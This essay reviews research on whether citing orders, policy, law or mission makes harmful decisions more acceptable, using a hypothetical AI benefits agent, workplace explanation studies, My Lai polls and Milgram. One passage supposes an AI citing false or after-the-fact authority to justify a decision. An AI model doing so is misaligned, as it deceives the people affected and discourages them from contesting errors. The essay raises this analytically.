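# Do people accept a harmful AI decision more readily when the AI cites orders, policy or law?

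## What it means for an AI to cite authority, and what counts as acceptance

Companies and governments use AI systems to make decisions that leave people worse off, such as refusing a loan, closing an account or stopping a welfare payment. The person affected usually wants to know why. The system can explain the facts of the case, or it can cite authority by saying that an operator instructed it, a policy requires the decision, the law leaves no choice, or the mission of the organisation it works for comes first. The question is whether citing authority leads people to see the decision as more legitimate, place the blame elsewhere, or go along with the decision more readily.

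Sociologists have studied explanations of this kind from people since at least the 1950s, but the evidence about AI is newer and patchier. Most studies test only one part of the question, such as the effect of an excuse when a human manager gives it, or how much people blame a robot that explains nothing. Combining their findings requires careful wording, because "authority", "excuse" and "acceptance" can each mean several things.

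### Excuses and justifications

In *Accounts*, the sociologists Scott and Lyman (1968) defined an *account* as a statement that someone makes to explain conduct that others find unexpected or improper. People ask for an account when conduct has already raised a doubt, so nobody asks a married couple why they live with their children. The definition covers other people's conduct as well as the speaker's own, so an AI gives an account when it explains what it did, and so does an agency that explains what its AI did.

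Sometimes the other party supplies the account. Poulson, Carter and Crowley (2017), in *Cooperative Accounts*, describe a game warden in Virginia who found a hunter with an untagged deer and told him, in a friendly way, that he had to remember to tag it first thing. The hunter took the hint and explained that he hadn't thought about the tag. Similarly, people who get no explanation from an AI may supply one themselves ("it only does what they programmed it to do"). If they do, giving no explanation is not quite a clean baseline for an experiment.

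Scott and Lyman divided accounts into excuses and justifications. In an excuse, the speaker admits that the act was bad but denies full responsibility for it. In a justification, the speaker accepts responsibility but denies that the act was wrong, or as wrong as it looks. *Accounting for organizational misconduct*, a later paper on corporate wrongdoing, classifies accounts by whether the speaker admits that the act did some net harm and whether the speaker admits responsibility for it. The speaker admits both in a concession, neither in a refusal, only responsibility in a justification, and only net harm in an excuse. Because the test is net harm, a landlord's agent who thinks the law rightly requires an eviction can grant that the tenant suffers and still maintain that the eviction is right.

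Citing authority can be either a justification or an excuse. In Scott and Lyman's example, a soldier who has killed in combat can justify it by arguing that the dead were enemies and deserved it, or excuse it by saying he had to follow orders. "My supervisor ordered it" is also an excuse, because it doesn't dispute that the act was bad but shifts the responsibility to someone else. "The law requires this, and rightly" is a justification, because it defends the act itself. Many statements, such as "This is our policy", could be either, and the listener has to guess which from the context.

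The standard typologies show the same ambiguity. In 1957 the criminologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza proposed five "techniques of neutralization", by which young offenders reconciled themselves to breaking norms they otherwise accepted. *A Model of Neutralization Techniques* (Kaptein and van Helvoort, 2019) recounts the five, two of which bear on authority: "denial of responsibility" and "appeal to higher loyalties". Scott and Lyman classed denial of responsibility as an excuse, along with other pleas that the speaker lacked full knowledge or free will. They classed appeal to loyalty as a justification, but added in a footnote that it can also be an excuse if the speaker concedes that the act was wrong and acted under someone's domination or out of fear of what that person would do.

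Later writers tend to treat citing authority as a justification. Felson and Ribner, in *An Attributional Approach to Accounts and Sanctions for Criminal Violence*, define an excuse as a denial that the speaker caused or intended the act, and a justification as a claim that some overriding norm, value or authority made it acceptable. *Public accounts*, an analysis of letters to the editor that defended sports teams' use of Native American symbols, found mostly justifications and lists "claim of authority" as one of four types. Criminal law has also long treated some official acts as justified. The encyclopedia article *Justification* cites the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who considered killing "for the advancement of public justice" a standard case of justified killing. The article's example is police officers who shoot escaping convicts. Morawetz (1986), in *Reconstructing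 the Criminal Defenses*, classes privilege, a legal permission to do what the law otherwise forbids, as a justification, along with self-defence.

So the type of account depends on whether the speaker concedes that the act was wrong, and the authority cited doesn't settle that by itself. Kaptein and van Helvoort collected 1,251 examples of neutralizations and sorted them into two families, those that deny the misconduct and those that deny responsibility for it. They point out that the order matters. Someone who tries and fails to show that the conduct was acceptable can still deny responsibility, but someone who starts by denying responsibility has already conceded that a norm was broken. An AI agent that opens with "I had instructions" therefore gives up the claim that its act was acceptable, which it could still defend if it opened with "the law rightly requires this."

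According to Scott and Lyman, organisations supply their staff with ready-made accounts of this kind in the form of rules, and clients accept them as at least reasonable because everybody knows that people follow rules. But an account fails when the event is too grave for it. People may forgive someone who carelessly lets a pet turtle drown, but not someone who is equally careless with a baby. Scott and Lyman's example of this failure for accounts that cite rules and orders was the trials of Nazi war criminals.

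Some evidence suggests that an account can even backfire when the harm is grave. Felson and Ribner studied 226 men in New York State prisons for homicide or serious assault and compared each man's explanation with the share of the maximum sentence that the judge had imposed. Men who denied their guilt got the harshest sentences, men who offered excuses or justifications got milder ones, and men who admitted guilt without any explanation got the mildest. The effect was small, with the accounts explaining about 5 percent of the variation in maximum sentences after controls for the type of crime, prior arrests and the number of blows. Officials recorded the accounts only after sentencing, so the study assumes that the men hadn't changed their stories.

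A mail survey of psychologists, *Accounts Offered For Unethical Research Practices*, found the opposite for denial. Its respondents read about a researcher who had plagiarised a paper or made up data, and they judged him most kindly when he denied it and most harshly when he justified it. The results plausibly differ because the New York courts had already settled the question of guilt, while the psychologists had only a short description and the researcher's own words. Together, the studies suggest that no one type of account works best in every setting. Neither study included an appeal to orders or rules as a separate category.

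### The authorities an AI can cite

An AI agent acts for a person or organisation, called its *principal*. It can cite at least four things, which differ in how much of the decision they leave to the agent.

A direct instruction leaves the agent the least discretion, because someone entitled to direct it told it to do this particular thing in this particular case. That makes an instruction the most natural excuse, and it also gives the injured party a person to be angry with. A standing policy is more general. Someone wrote it before the case came up, which may ease the suspicion that anyone acted out of spite, but the agent itself still had to decide that the policy covered the case.

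A law binds the agency as well as the AI acting for it, so the agency can give the same explanation as its AI, and the blame passes to a legislature that the affected family will never meet. People who respect the lawmaker may also think something is right because it is the law, so the same citation can serve as a justification instead of an excuse.

A principal's goal is the loosest of the four. An agent that cites the mission ("we have to protect the fund") tells the listener what the principal wants, but not that the principal required this act. Because the agent chose the means, citing the goal seems unlikely to work well as an excuse, and if it persuades anyone, it probably does so as a justification. In *How Can Explanations Be Used to Foster Organizational Justice?*, Bobocel and Zdaniuk (2005) call this an "ideological account", in which a manager reframes a decision by appealing to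 higher values and goals, and they class it as a form of justification. These differences follow from the logic of the accounts, and experiments are needed to show whether people respond to them.

Citing an authority is different from being one. An AI that cites an authority is in the position of the soldier in Scott and Lyman's example. In an experiment where people carry out a robot's commands, the robot is in the officer's position, so the results bear on obedience to machines, which is a separate subject. The AI is also the authority when a clerk tells a client that "the system decided", because the clerk is giving the account and citing the AI.

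A citation can also be false. The instruction may not exist, or the policy may exist but not cover the case. The policy may also cover the case but have played no part in the decision, with the AI citing it afterwards because it sounds like a reason. Readers usually can't tell. If they believe a false citation, it should affect them about as much as a true one, so if citing authority raises acceptance, false citations could also discourage people from contesting bad decisions.

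### What studies measure

"Acceptance" is the least precise word in the question. Studies of harmful decisions measure at least six outcomes: wrongness, blame of the agent, blame of the principal, legitimacy, trust, and acceptance in a narrower sense. Some papers use one of these as a proxy for another.

Wrongness is a judgment about the act, such as whether the payment should have stopped. Blame is a judgment about how much criticism a party deserves for the harm. Experimenters have to ask about the agent and the principal separately, because an account may only shift blame between them. Legitimacy is the judgment that the decision-maker had the right to decide and that the decision deserves respect, even from people who dislike it. Trust is whether people would rely on this decision-maker next time. Acceptance, in the narrow sense, is behaviour, which means complying, not appealing, not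 punishing and continuing to deal with whoever made the decision.

The difference between wrongness and blame has the best-developed theory. *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) argues that people can call an act wrong without giving grounds, but need some grounds to blame a person. In their model, an observer who notices a norm violation asks whether an agent caused it and then whether the agent did so intentionally. If it was intentional, blame depends on how well the agent's reasons justify the act. If it was unintentional, blame depends on whether the agent should have prevented the outcome and whether it could have.

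In this model, an order can affect blame in two ways. If people think that an AI stopped a payment on purpose, the order counts as the AI's reason, and it will lower blame only to the extent that they find it a good reason. If they don't think of the AI as intending anything, they may ask what it could have prevented, and then it matters whether the AI was able to refuse. Observers can ask the same questions about the supervisor who gave the order, and may blame the supervisor more as a result. Citing an order could therefore lower blame for the AI and raise it for the supervisor without changing how wrong people think the act was. Malle and colleagues wrote about human agents, so applying the model to an AI is an extrapolation.

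Older experiments with human offenders show that an excuse can change one outcome without changing another, so a study that measures only one can miss the excuse's effect. For a master's thesis, *The Effects of Mitigating Circumstances on Attributions of Responsibility*, Huff (1983) showed students a videotape about a man who had shot several people from a rooftop. In a conversation with his lawyer, the man pleaded coercion, drugs or insanity. The choice of excuse did not affect how responsible the students held him, legally or morally. But coercion lowered the expected chance of conviction and the recommended sentence more than the other two excuses did.

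Huff's students also thought the man who pleaded insanity was more likely to do something similar again than the man who pleaded coercion or drugs. An excuse can therefore affect what people expect someone to do next, as well as how they judge what he did. A person who acted under orders may have hated it and may refuse next time. An AI agent that stops payments whenever a supervisor tells it to will presumably keep doing so. People who hear "I had instructions" from the agent might blame it less for that decision but also trust it less with later ones.

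Accounts also affect what people infer about motives. In *Verbal Accounts And Attributions Of Social Motives*, Tedeschi, Riordan and colleagues (1983) had an assistant explain his behaviour to participants in different ways. Participants who heard him plead ignorance tended to see him as apathetic. Those who heard an appeal to equity, which they apparently found illegitimate, thought him deceitful. A failed account may make the speaker look worse than before, and for a fault that was not originally in question.

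Legitimacy and acceptance can diverge for more ordinary reasons. A family may think a decision is outrageous but not appeal, because appeals take time and the parents work evenings. Another family may agree that the agency has the right to decide but appeal because it got a figure wrong. The choice of participants in a study also matters. Bobocel and Zdaniuk note that some research on explanations uses people affected by the decision, while some uses onlookers, such as members of the public who read about layoffs at a company they have no connection to. Onlookers can report whether they think a decision was wrong or who is to blame, but researchers can't observe whether they appeal, because they have nothing to appeal.

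*Procedural justice*, the perceived fairness of how someone made a decision rather than of the decision itself, links explanations to acceptance. A good deal of evidence from courts and workplaces supports the claim that people put up with bad outcomes more readily when they think the procedure was fair. But employees, like most people who deal with an organisation, rarely see the procedure. Bobocel and Zdaniuk report the view that a leader's explanation may be the main basis, sometimes the only one, on which employees judge whether they were treated fairly. They write that people value a credible explanation because it conveys respect and because it contains information about why and how someone decided. An appeal to authority may convey little respect and little information. For example, "My supervisor instructed me" identifies who decided but doesn't explain how.

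### A stopped housing payment

Suppose a city's benefits agency uses an AI agent to review housing support, and the agent stops the monthly payment to a family of four. The payroll record it checked shows an income of $3,100 for March, and the limit for a family that size is $2,900. The family gets one of five messages.

| Message | What the agent claims | What it could change most directly |
|---|---|---|
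| "Your housing payment has ended." | Nothing beyond the decision | Nothing, though the family may fill in a reason |
| "My supervisor instructed me to end your payment." | Someone else decided | Blame, which moves from the agent to the supervisor |
| "Agency rules require me to end your payment." | A general rule left no choice | Blame of the agent; perhaps legitimacy |
| "The agency must keep its funds for the families in greatest need." | The decision serves a good purpose | Wrongness and legitimacy |
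| "Your income in March was $3,100. The limit for a family of four is $2,900." | The decision fits facts that the family can check | Procedural justice; acceptance, in either direction |

The message about the supervisor is an excuse and doesn't defend the decision. It may make the decision look worse, since the family may wonder why a supervisor took an interest in them. The message about rules removes that worry, because a rule presumably applies to everyone in the same position. But it is close to what psychologists call a *placebic* explanation, a statement that has the form of a reason but contains no information. The family doesn't learn which rule applied or what about their circumstances triggered it. If the agent named a statute instead, the agency could also use that statement as an excuse.

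In the message about greatest need, the agent offers a justification that works only if the family shares the goal and believes that stopping their payment serves it. A family short of money for rent may well accept the goal but reject the claim that stopping their payment serves it. An onlooker who reads the same message in an online experiment has less reason to object, so a study of onlookers could overstate how well an appeal to the mission works.

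The message with the income figures cites no authority, although the limit it relies on is a rule. If an experimenter compares it with the message about agency rules, both the authority cited and the amount of information vary, so the experimenter can't tell which of them caused any difference in acceptance. A better design would give every participant the figures and mention the supervisor, the rule or the goal to only some of them.

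Suppose the March income included a one-off payment of back wages. The family that received the figures can see the mistake and appeal, and it may well rate the procedure as fairer than the other families do. The family that was told about the supervisor can complain about that person but has no figures to check for errors. If the agency treats few appeals as a sign of acceptance, the decision could appear to have been accepted more readily when the message cited the supervisor.

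## Managers who say the decision was out of their hands

Since the 1980s, researchers have studied a workplace case similar to the stopped housing payment, in which a boss turns down an employee's proposal or request for money and explains that circumstances left no choice. These studies test one part of the question, the account given for the decision. A human manager is responsible for the decision, and more often cites a bad economy than an order or a rule. The studies are still useful for thinking about AI because they distinguish the claim that a decision was out of someone's hands from the reasons for believing it.

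### Excuses for a questionable boss

*Interactional Fairness Judgments* (Bies and Shapiro, 1987) reported two experiments and a survey. Bies and Shapiro used "interactional fairness" to mean how properly a decision-maker treats people while carrying out a procedure. That treatment can be poor even if the procedure is sound.

In the first experiment, 56 MBA students arbitrated a grievance in which a boss got the recognition for a promotion plan that his assistant brand manager seemed to have developed. Half of the students also read a memo from a manager who had attended the meeting where the boss presented the plan. According to the memo, the boss had mentioned his assistant's work at the start, colleagues had advised him during the coffee break to change his approach, and he probably didn't mean to claim credit when he later called it "his plan". Students who read the memo rated the boss's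 fairness to his assistant at 3.7 on average on a nine-point scale, compared with 2.3 among the others. Their approval of the boss was also higher, at 14.4 compared with 10.0 on a scale from 3 to 27.

Students who read the excuse rated the boss as less unfair than other students did, but still on the unfair side of the scale. The excuse also had the advantage of coming from a bystander whom the case materials described as unbiased, whereas people who say they had no choice are usually defending themselves.

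The second experiment comes closer to a citation of authority. Bies and Shapiro asked 87 business students with jobs to imagine receiving a letter about a sale or a budget request that brought them $145,000 instead of the $205,000 they had expected. For half of them, the letter included an explanation: two customers had cut their orders, revenue would fall, and "a ceiling has been placed" on new spending. This wording implies that someone set the ceiling, without naming them, and the letter also includes the reason for it. With the explanation, fairness ratings rose from 15.2 to 19.0 for the sale and from 14.4 to 18.4 for the budget, again on a scale from 3 to 27. Approval of the decision-maker rose from 4.8 to 7.1 out of nine for the sale, and from 4.8 to 5.9 for the budget.

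The students also rated whether the explanation was adequate. Once Bies and Shapiro controlled for those ratings, including an excuse in the letter no longer made a difference to fairness or approval. They concluded that the excuse had its effect by making the explanation seem adequate. This is plausible, but the design can't fully establish it, because students who felt well treated for some other reason may also have rated the explanation adequate. The paper also prints identical statistics for adequacy in the fairness and approval analyses, so one set may be a copying error.

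In the survey, 102 people, most of them MBA students, described a time when their current boss had rejected something they proposed or asked for. They rated how far the boss had blamed circumstances beyond his or her control and how adequately the boss had explained the refusal. The two ratings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. The adequacy of the explanation strongly predicted how fairly people thought the boss had treated them, with a standardised regression weight of 0.83, where 0 means no relationship. The weight for blaming circumstances was 0.01. The pattern was the same for the fairness of the procedure, approval of the boss, and anger and resentment.

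The second experiment, in which the excuse clearly helped, compared it with no explanation at all. In the survey, bosses who didn't blame circumstances may have explained themselves in some other way, which could be why the two results seem to conflict. Together, they suggest that explaining a refusal is better than staying silent, but that "it was out of my hands" is no better than other explanations unless the employee finds it adequate. The survey relied on memory, and the same people rated both the explanation and the boss, which probably makes adequacy look more important than it was. Neither weakness seems likely to hide a large benefit of merely saying the decision was out of the boss's hands.

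In 1988 Bies and Shapiro returned to the subject with Larry Cummings, in a paper on whether it is enough for a manager to say "it's not my fault". In Bobocel and Zdaniuk's summary of this early work, a manager's explanation helped only when people found it adequate and sincere.

### Evidence from 54 samples

*To justify or excuse?* (2003), a meta-analysis by John Shaw, Eric Wild and Jason Colquitt, combined 54 independent samples from earlier studies and found that explanations strongly affected fairness judgments and three kinds of response. Bobocel and Zdaniuk describe these responses as cooperation, such as effort at work; retaliation, ranging from blame and complaints to theft; and withdrawal, such as absence, quitting or taking one's business elsewhere. Several of these are forms of acceptance in the narrow sense, so explanations seem to do more than improve fairness ratings.

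Shaw, Wild and Colquitt also found in their meta-analysis that explanations helped more after unfavourable outcomes, and that excuses helped more than justifications. The first result seems to conflict with Scott and Lyman's view that an account fails when the event is too serious for it. Bobocel and Zdaniuk cite several individual studies that also found explanations made more difference when the outcome was worse.

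The two claims can both be true. A worse outcome gives people a stronger reason to want an explanation and more anger for it to reduce, but they may still end up dissatisfied. A good explanation might take someone who has lost a job from furious to angry, which is a large effect, while someone who has lost a parking space was never very angry to begin with. Workplace studies also cover a limited range of harms, such as refused requests, pay cuts and layoffs, so they can't show whether an account still helps when someone has been injured or killed, which is the kind of case Scott and Lyman had in mind.

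Evidence from real workplaces also calls for caution because managers choose when to explain. In one study that Bobocel and Zdaniuk describe, MBA students imagined having to lay people off. Those who imagined that their own mismanagement had caused the layoffs planned to spend less time explaining them than those who imagined an outside cause. In another study, pharmacists gave clients fewer explanations about a prescription that might be wrong when filling it posed a greater threat to their own legitimacy. If managers explain most when they are least to blame, employees who report a good explanation may be reacting partly to a more defensible decision. Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides who gets an explanation.

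### Would, could and should

Shaw, Wild and Colquitt derived their predictions from *fairness theory*, which the organisational psychologists Robert Folger and Russell Cropanzano developed. According to the theory, people judge bad news by comparing it with what might have happened instead. They ask, in effect, three questions:

1. Would I have been better off if things had gone differently?
2. Could the decision-maker have acted differently?
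3. Should the decision-maker have acted differently?

People hold the decision-maker responsible for an injustice only if they answer yes to all three questions. A convincing "no" to any of them weakens the complaint. People needn't ask the questions in this order, or consciously.

Folger studied the effect of explanations in a series of laboratory competitions. In one experiment with Martin, which Bies and Shapiro describe, participants learned after a contest that the experimenter had changed the rules for distributing the rewards, and that they had lost. Participants who heard good reasons for the change were more willing to recommend the experimenter for a permanent job than those who heard poor ones. Bobocel and Zdaniuk report that in this series of experiments, a credible explanation reduced anger and resentment when participants could imagine having done better under different procedures.

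Each type of account addresses a different question. A manager who points out that other departments lost even more is addressing the first, by offering a worse outcome for comparison. An excuse addresses the second, and a justification addresses the third.

In the housing example, the family would clearly have been better off if the payment had continued. By citing its supervisor's instruction, the agent partly answers the "could" question, but only for itself. The family may still think that it could have queried the instruction or refused to carry it out. The instruction leaves the "should" question open, so even if the family believes the agent, their complaint just shifts to the supervisor, who presumably did have a choice.

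An agent can also answer the "could" question by citing a policy, and because a policy suggests equal treatment, it can partly answer the "should" question too. The family can still object that the rule is unjust, that it doesn't cover them, or that the agency wrote the rule and could change it.

Fairness theory also suggests why excuses might work better than justifications. A person can accept that the manager had no choice without agreeing that the outcome was right, whereas accepting a justification means agreeing with the outcome despite having just lost something. Excuses have this advantage only if the listener believes there was no choice, and people may judge that differently for an AI than for a manager. People who assume that software can only do what its operators tell it to do already believe the AI had no choice, so the excuse would add little. People who think the AI could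 have refused may not accept an instruction alone as an excuse. The workplace studies don't test either possibility.

### Why some accounts fail

An explanation can fail because it is vague. Bobocel and Zdaniuk review a series of laboratory and workplace experiments in which Jerald Greenberg found that explanations worked better when they gave thorough information about why and how the decision was made, and when the speaker showed concern for the person affected. The two effects added up, so explanations that did both worked best. An AI can easily add a considerate sentence to "I was instructed to", but that may not be enough, because the explanation would still give little information about why or how the decision was made.

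A stock phrase about policy may even be worse than no explanation. Skarlicki, Folger and Gee gave some participants bad news with a polite message or an apology but nothing of substance. According to Bobocel and Zdaniuk, these participants thought the treatment less fair, and suspected more manipulation, than participants who got the bad news alone. In an experiment by Bobocel and Farrell, observers likewise saw more unfairness when a diversity policy came with an inadequate excuse than when it came with no explanation.

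Bies and Shapiro suggested that people don't process explanations "mindlessly" when the outcome is bad for them, and that they want enough proof to decide whether the decision-maker was responsible. If so, a placebic explanation should do poorly with people who have just lost something, even if it works on people who have little at stake.

People also judge whether the speaker is sincere, partly from cues unrelated to the argument. Debra Shapiro and colleagues found that the features of a good explanation counted for more when someone delivered it orally than in writing, which is how most AI decisions reach people. This may be because tone of voice makes the speaker seem more sincere.

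How people react to a decision also depends on their relationship with whoever explains it. In a survey described by Bobocel and Zdaniuk, nurses whose hospital was changing how they worked accepted management's explanation more readily if they had a good relationship with the hospital and if their co-workers accepted it. In a study of layoffs, the remaining employees thought the process fairer if they had first heard the news from their own manager, especially if they had got on well with that manager more than a year earlier. People have no such relationship with an automated notice, although trust in the agency that sends it might partly make up for that.

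An excuse can also fail because of how people have been treated in the past. Davidson and Friedman found that an excuse did not make Black respondents see less injustice in a wrong done to a hypothetical Black victim. They attributed this "persistent injustice effect" to respondents identifying with the victim and having experienced injustice themselves. The same explanation may therefore reassure people whom an institution has usually treated well but not those it hasn't. An average over both groups would hide this difference.

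### Do excuses really work better than justifications?

The ranking in the meta-analysis may depend on what else an excuse contains. Bobocel, Agar and colleagues (1998), in *Managerial Accounts and Fairness Perception in Conflict Resolution*, pointed out that earlier studies had typically not separated whether managers played down their own responsibility from whether they gave a reason that made the decision legitimate. The letter in Bies and Shapiro's second experiment blamed the economy, which both played down the manager's responsibility and gave a sensible reason for spending less. When such a letter improves ratings, the improvement could be due to the reason.

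Research on customers has had similar results. Bradley and Sparks (2012), in *Explanations*, asked people to imagine that a company had failed to provide a service properly, and varied the type of explanation, the size of the failure and the compensation. Apologies and excuses left people more satisfied than justifications or comparisons with someone worse off, but only when people thought the explanation was good. The average benefit of excuses in the meta-analysis is therefore probably a poor predictor of how people will respond to an AI agent that cites an instruction without any detail.

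Conlon and Murray found the reverse ranking when they examined companies' replies to written customer complaints. Bobocel and Zdaniuk report that customers reacted better to replies that accepted responsibility, including justifications and apologies, than to replies that denied it, including excuses. Conlon and Murray's explanation was that people who bother to complain have already decided who is to blame, so an excuse comes too late to change their minds.

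Building on this, Bobocel and Zdaniuk suggest that the best type of account depends on what the listener is trying to work out. While people are still deciding whether they have suffered an injustice, a justification may persuade them that they haven't. Once they are sure they have but don't yet know whom to blame, an excuse may work better. When they have decided who is to blame and want a remedy, they may respond best to an apology. The suggestion is untested, and Bobocel and Zdaniuk suspect that people go through these stages very quickly. If it is right, though, saying "the rules required it" could help in the notice that announces a decision but irritate the same person in the reply to an appeal.

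The ranking is therefore too weak to show that listeners generally prefer excuses. It is even weaker when a manager cites a policy, because that can be an excuse or a justification, and studies comparing the two usually don't ask listeners which one they heard.

### What an excuse costs

Even a successful excuse can damage the reputation of the person who makes it. Bobocel and colleagues asked participants to imagine that their manager had denied their request. According to the later review, participants found a manager who shifted responsibility to others friendlier and more likeable than one who accepted responsibility or gave no account, but also a weaker leader. Similarly, users might stop blaming an AI agent for a refusal but also stop expecting it to solve problems.

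The psychologist Barry Schlenker and his colleagues argued that excuses can make people look deceitful, ineffectual and self-absorbed. They thought excuses were more likely to do good if they were credible, preserved goodwill, and left the speaker committed to important tasks that would come up again. To meet the last condition, a manager who blames head office for this year's budget would have to add something like a promise to argue for a bigger one next year.

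Bies and Shapiro warned that leaders may begin to lose support if they make too many excuses, and that a false excuse could cause lasting anger and mistrust if people found out. They didn't test either warning, since each participant dealt with a single incident. The first warning may apply more strongly to AI systems, because a manager gives an excuse to a few people who know the circumstances, while an AI can send the same excuse to thousands of strangers who can compare what they received. If the families who lost their housing payments all got the same line about agency rules, some might take it as proof of equal treatment and others as proof that nobody had looked at their case.

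Listeners also have some grounds to doubt that a policy is the real reason for a refusal. Bisel and Kramer (2014), in *Denying What Workers Believe Are Unethical Workplace Requests*, asked 234 working adults how they would respond to an unethical request from a supervisor, a co-worker or a subordinate. People who privately thought the request was wrong tended to cite company policy and avoid openly moral language. They used policy as a tactful cover for a good motive, but anyone who has done this knows that policy can cover other motives too.

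An explanation may also harm the person who receives it. Bobocel and Zdaniuk report that in studies of rejected job applicants, adequate explanations lowered people's confidence in their own abilities, presumably because applicants who thought the process was fair blamed themselves for the rejection. In a study of layoffs, workers who had been in a programme encouraging open communication with management reacted more favourably to the layoff process but blamed themselves more, although self-blame was low overall. An excuse that cites a supervisor's order is unlikely to have this effect, because it gives the people affected someone else to blame.

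## Soldiers' orders and court rulings: when people accept harm from a lawful authority

The workplace studies don't cover grave harm done on a direct order. The best-documented case of such harm is that of William Calley, a US Army lieutenant convicted of murder by a court-martial in March 1971. Pollsters asked the public about his case within days. It bears on how people judge a harmful act when an authority is behind it, though the one who acted was a human, not an AI.

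### Lieutenant Calley's defence

On 16 March 1968, Calley's company entered the Vietnamese hamlet of My Lai expecting to fight an enemy battalion. The soldiers found old men, women and children, and killed hundreds of them. In *The My Lai Massacre*, the first chapter of their book on "crimes of obedience", Kelman and Hamilton (1989) recount how Calley had his men herd villagers together, then shot them with the help of a few of the men. He stood trial for 102 killings, and the jury found him guilty of 22 after a record 13 days, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Military Jury Finds Calley Guilty of My Lai Shootings*.

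Calley testified that his captain, Ernest Medina, had ordered him to go in and destroy the enemy. He said his training had taught him to assume that every order was legal, and to carry out a doubtful one first and complain afterwards. He didn't concede that he had done wrong, so his plea was closer to a justification than to an excuse. It remains unclear whether Medina ordered the killing of civilians. The instructions were vague at every level, and by the time of the trials most of the men who had heard them had reason to fear prosecution.

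The judge told the jurors that an order to kill unresisting people would have been illegal. Such an order could excuse Calley only if he hadn't known it was illegal and a person of ordinary sense wouldn't have known either. He added that "the obedience of a soldier is not the obedience of an automaton." Several of Calley's men had refused to shoot or had found ways to avoid it, which damaged his case because an officer would be expected to judge an order at least as well as his privates.

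According to *Obeying Orders* (Osiel, 1998), modern military law generally excuses a soldier who obeys a criminal order unless anyone would see at once that the order was illegal. Civilians get less protection, since US courts usually reject the defence that they were told to break the law (Isenman, 1990, *Crimes of Obedience*, a review of Kelman and Hamilton's book).

### What the public made of the orders

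Most Americans took Calley's side. Time's *The Clamor Over Calley* reported that the Texas senate called for a presidential pardon, and that two veterans in Oklahoma tried to surrender to the police for their own war crimes.

Famous Trials, an online archive, reproduces the opinion polls from that April. Louis Harris and Associates interviewed 1,600 people. Of these, 77 percent agreed that the soldiers at My Lai "were only following orders from their higher ups" and 65 percent disagreed with the verdict. Gallup asked 522 people whether they approved of the verdict and, if not, why. Of the whole sample, 56 percent disapproved because many others shared the responsibility, and 15 percent because they didn't think a crime had taken place.

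So most people seem to have taken Calley's orders as an excuse, although he had offered them as something like a justification. Relatively few defended the killings, but many objected to one lieutenant alone being punished for them. The evidence for this is a little weak, because Gallup's question offered only those two reasons. Someone who thinks others share the responsibility may also think Calley had a lot of it.

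A few weeks after the trial, the social psychologist Herbert Kelman and his colleague Lee Lawrence (later V. Lee Hamilton) ran a more detailed survey. Their national sample had 990 adults, according to *The Social Psychology of Authority* (Tyler, 1990), another review of the book. Most respondents disapproved of the trial, and Isenman reports that half said they would have obeyed orders in a situation like My Lai.

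Kelman and Lawrence found that people disagreed about whether a subordinate is responsible for what he does under orders. Those who held the subordinate responsible generally approved of Calley's trial. They said that Calley should have refused his orders, and that they would have refused too. Those who held his superiors responsible disapproved of the trial and tended to see Calley as a soldier doing his duty. They also saw no difference between his act and a bombing raid that kills civilians, while the first group saw a large difference because civilian deaths aren't the aim of a raid.

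In *Paradoxes in Responsibility Attribution*, Hamilton (1976) suggested that the two groups were, in a sense, judging different events. One group saw a man killing unarmed people, while the other saw a man following an order to kill suspected enemies. Both descriptions were accurate, and each person's verdict on Calley may have followed from how they saw the event rather than from a later weighing of blame.

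Hamilton also distinguished two kinds of responsibility. The person who pulls the trigger causes the death most directly, while the superior is responsible because of his role, whether or not he caused anything. After the Second World War, for example, an American tribunal convicted the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for crimes committed by his troops, even though he had largely lost contact with them. If people judge the two kinds of responsibility separately, an order can increase blame for the person who gave it without reducing blame for the person who obeyed.

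Education was the strongest predictor of which side people took. More educated people were less likely to say they would shoot, even after Kelman and Hamilton controlled for characteristics such as race, gender and occupation. Tyler wondered whether educated people simply knew the respectable answer, though he noted that they were less inclined than others to agree with whatever an interviewer said. He also pointed out that Kelman and Hamilton's theory of attitudes to authority explained very little of the variation in people's views.

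Opinion may also have changed over time. In a second survey in 1976, a majority approved of the trial and said they would refuse to shoot. Isenman reads this as a shift in public attitudes, but the second survey covered only the Boston area, so the difference could be due to location as much as to the five years between the surveys.

The excuse could still work in 1989, in a case that involved no killing. A jury acquitted Oliver North, a former White House aide, of nine charges in the Iran-Contra affair, even though the judge had told the jurors that nobody, including the president, had the authority to order a crime. According to press reports that Isenman cites, they acquitted him on those charges because they saw him as a scapegoat for his superiors.

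### The same act with and without an order

None of the My Lai surveys included a version of the story without orders, so they can't show how much the orders changed people's judgments. Hamilton and Sanders (1995), in *Crimes of Obedience and Conformity in the Workplace*, made that comparison with about 600 people in each of Washington, Moscow and Tokyo.

In one of Hamilton and Sanders's four stories, Nick is in charge of waste disposal at a fertiliser plant that has gone over budget. He dumps chemical waste into the river, and a few people downstream fall ill. Some respondents heard that Nick decided this himself, some that the plant manager told him to, and some that he went along with his colleagues. Hamilton and Sanders also varied his rank, making him the manager in some versions. Respondents rated his responsibility from 0 to 100.

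Respondents held the actor most responsible when he acted on his own or had authority himself. Orders excused a manager less than they did a subordinate, and both rank and orders made more difference in Moscow and Tokyo than in Washington. If people judge AI systems the same way, "I was instructed to" should excuse an AI that processes forms more than one that runs the department, and the excuse should work better in some countries than in others.

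However, the experiment made the excuse easy to accept because the story stated the order as a fact. Someone who hears about an order from an AI agent usually has only the agent's word for it. Tyler raised a related doubt about My Lai. People sometimes obey because they feel they must, but they also cite orders afterwards to excuse things they did out of ambition or conviction. He thought some of the officers there might have been eager to please their superiors rather than reluctant to disobey them.

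### Commands and causes in Milgram's experiments

Orders may also differ from other appeals in how well they get people to take part in harm. In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give increasingly strong electric shocks to a man in the next room whenever he made a mistake in a memory test. The man was an actor and received no shocks. In the best-known versions, close to two-thirds of the volunteers continued to the maximum, 450 volts.

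Milgram concluded that people who enter a system of authority stop feeling responsible for their actions and worry instead about meeting the authority's expectations. But Live Science's *Contrary to Belief, Not Everyone Will Blindly Follow Orders* reports that compliance ranged from 0 to 93 percent across 18 conditions of his experiment. Compliance was highest when someone else administered the shocks, and it fell to zero when two experimenters gave contradictory orders.

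When a volunteer hesitated, the experimenter used up to four set "prods" in order. He first asked the volunteer to continue, then said that the experiment required it, then that it was absolutely essential, and finally that the volunteer had no other choice. The last prod is the closest to a bare order and was the least successful, but it may have failed because the experimenter used it only on people who had already resisted the other three.

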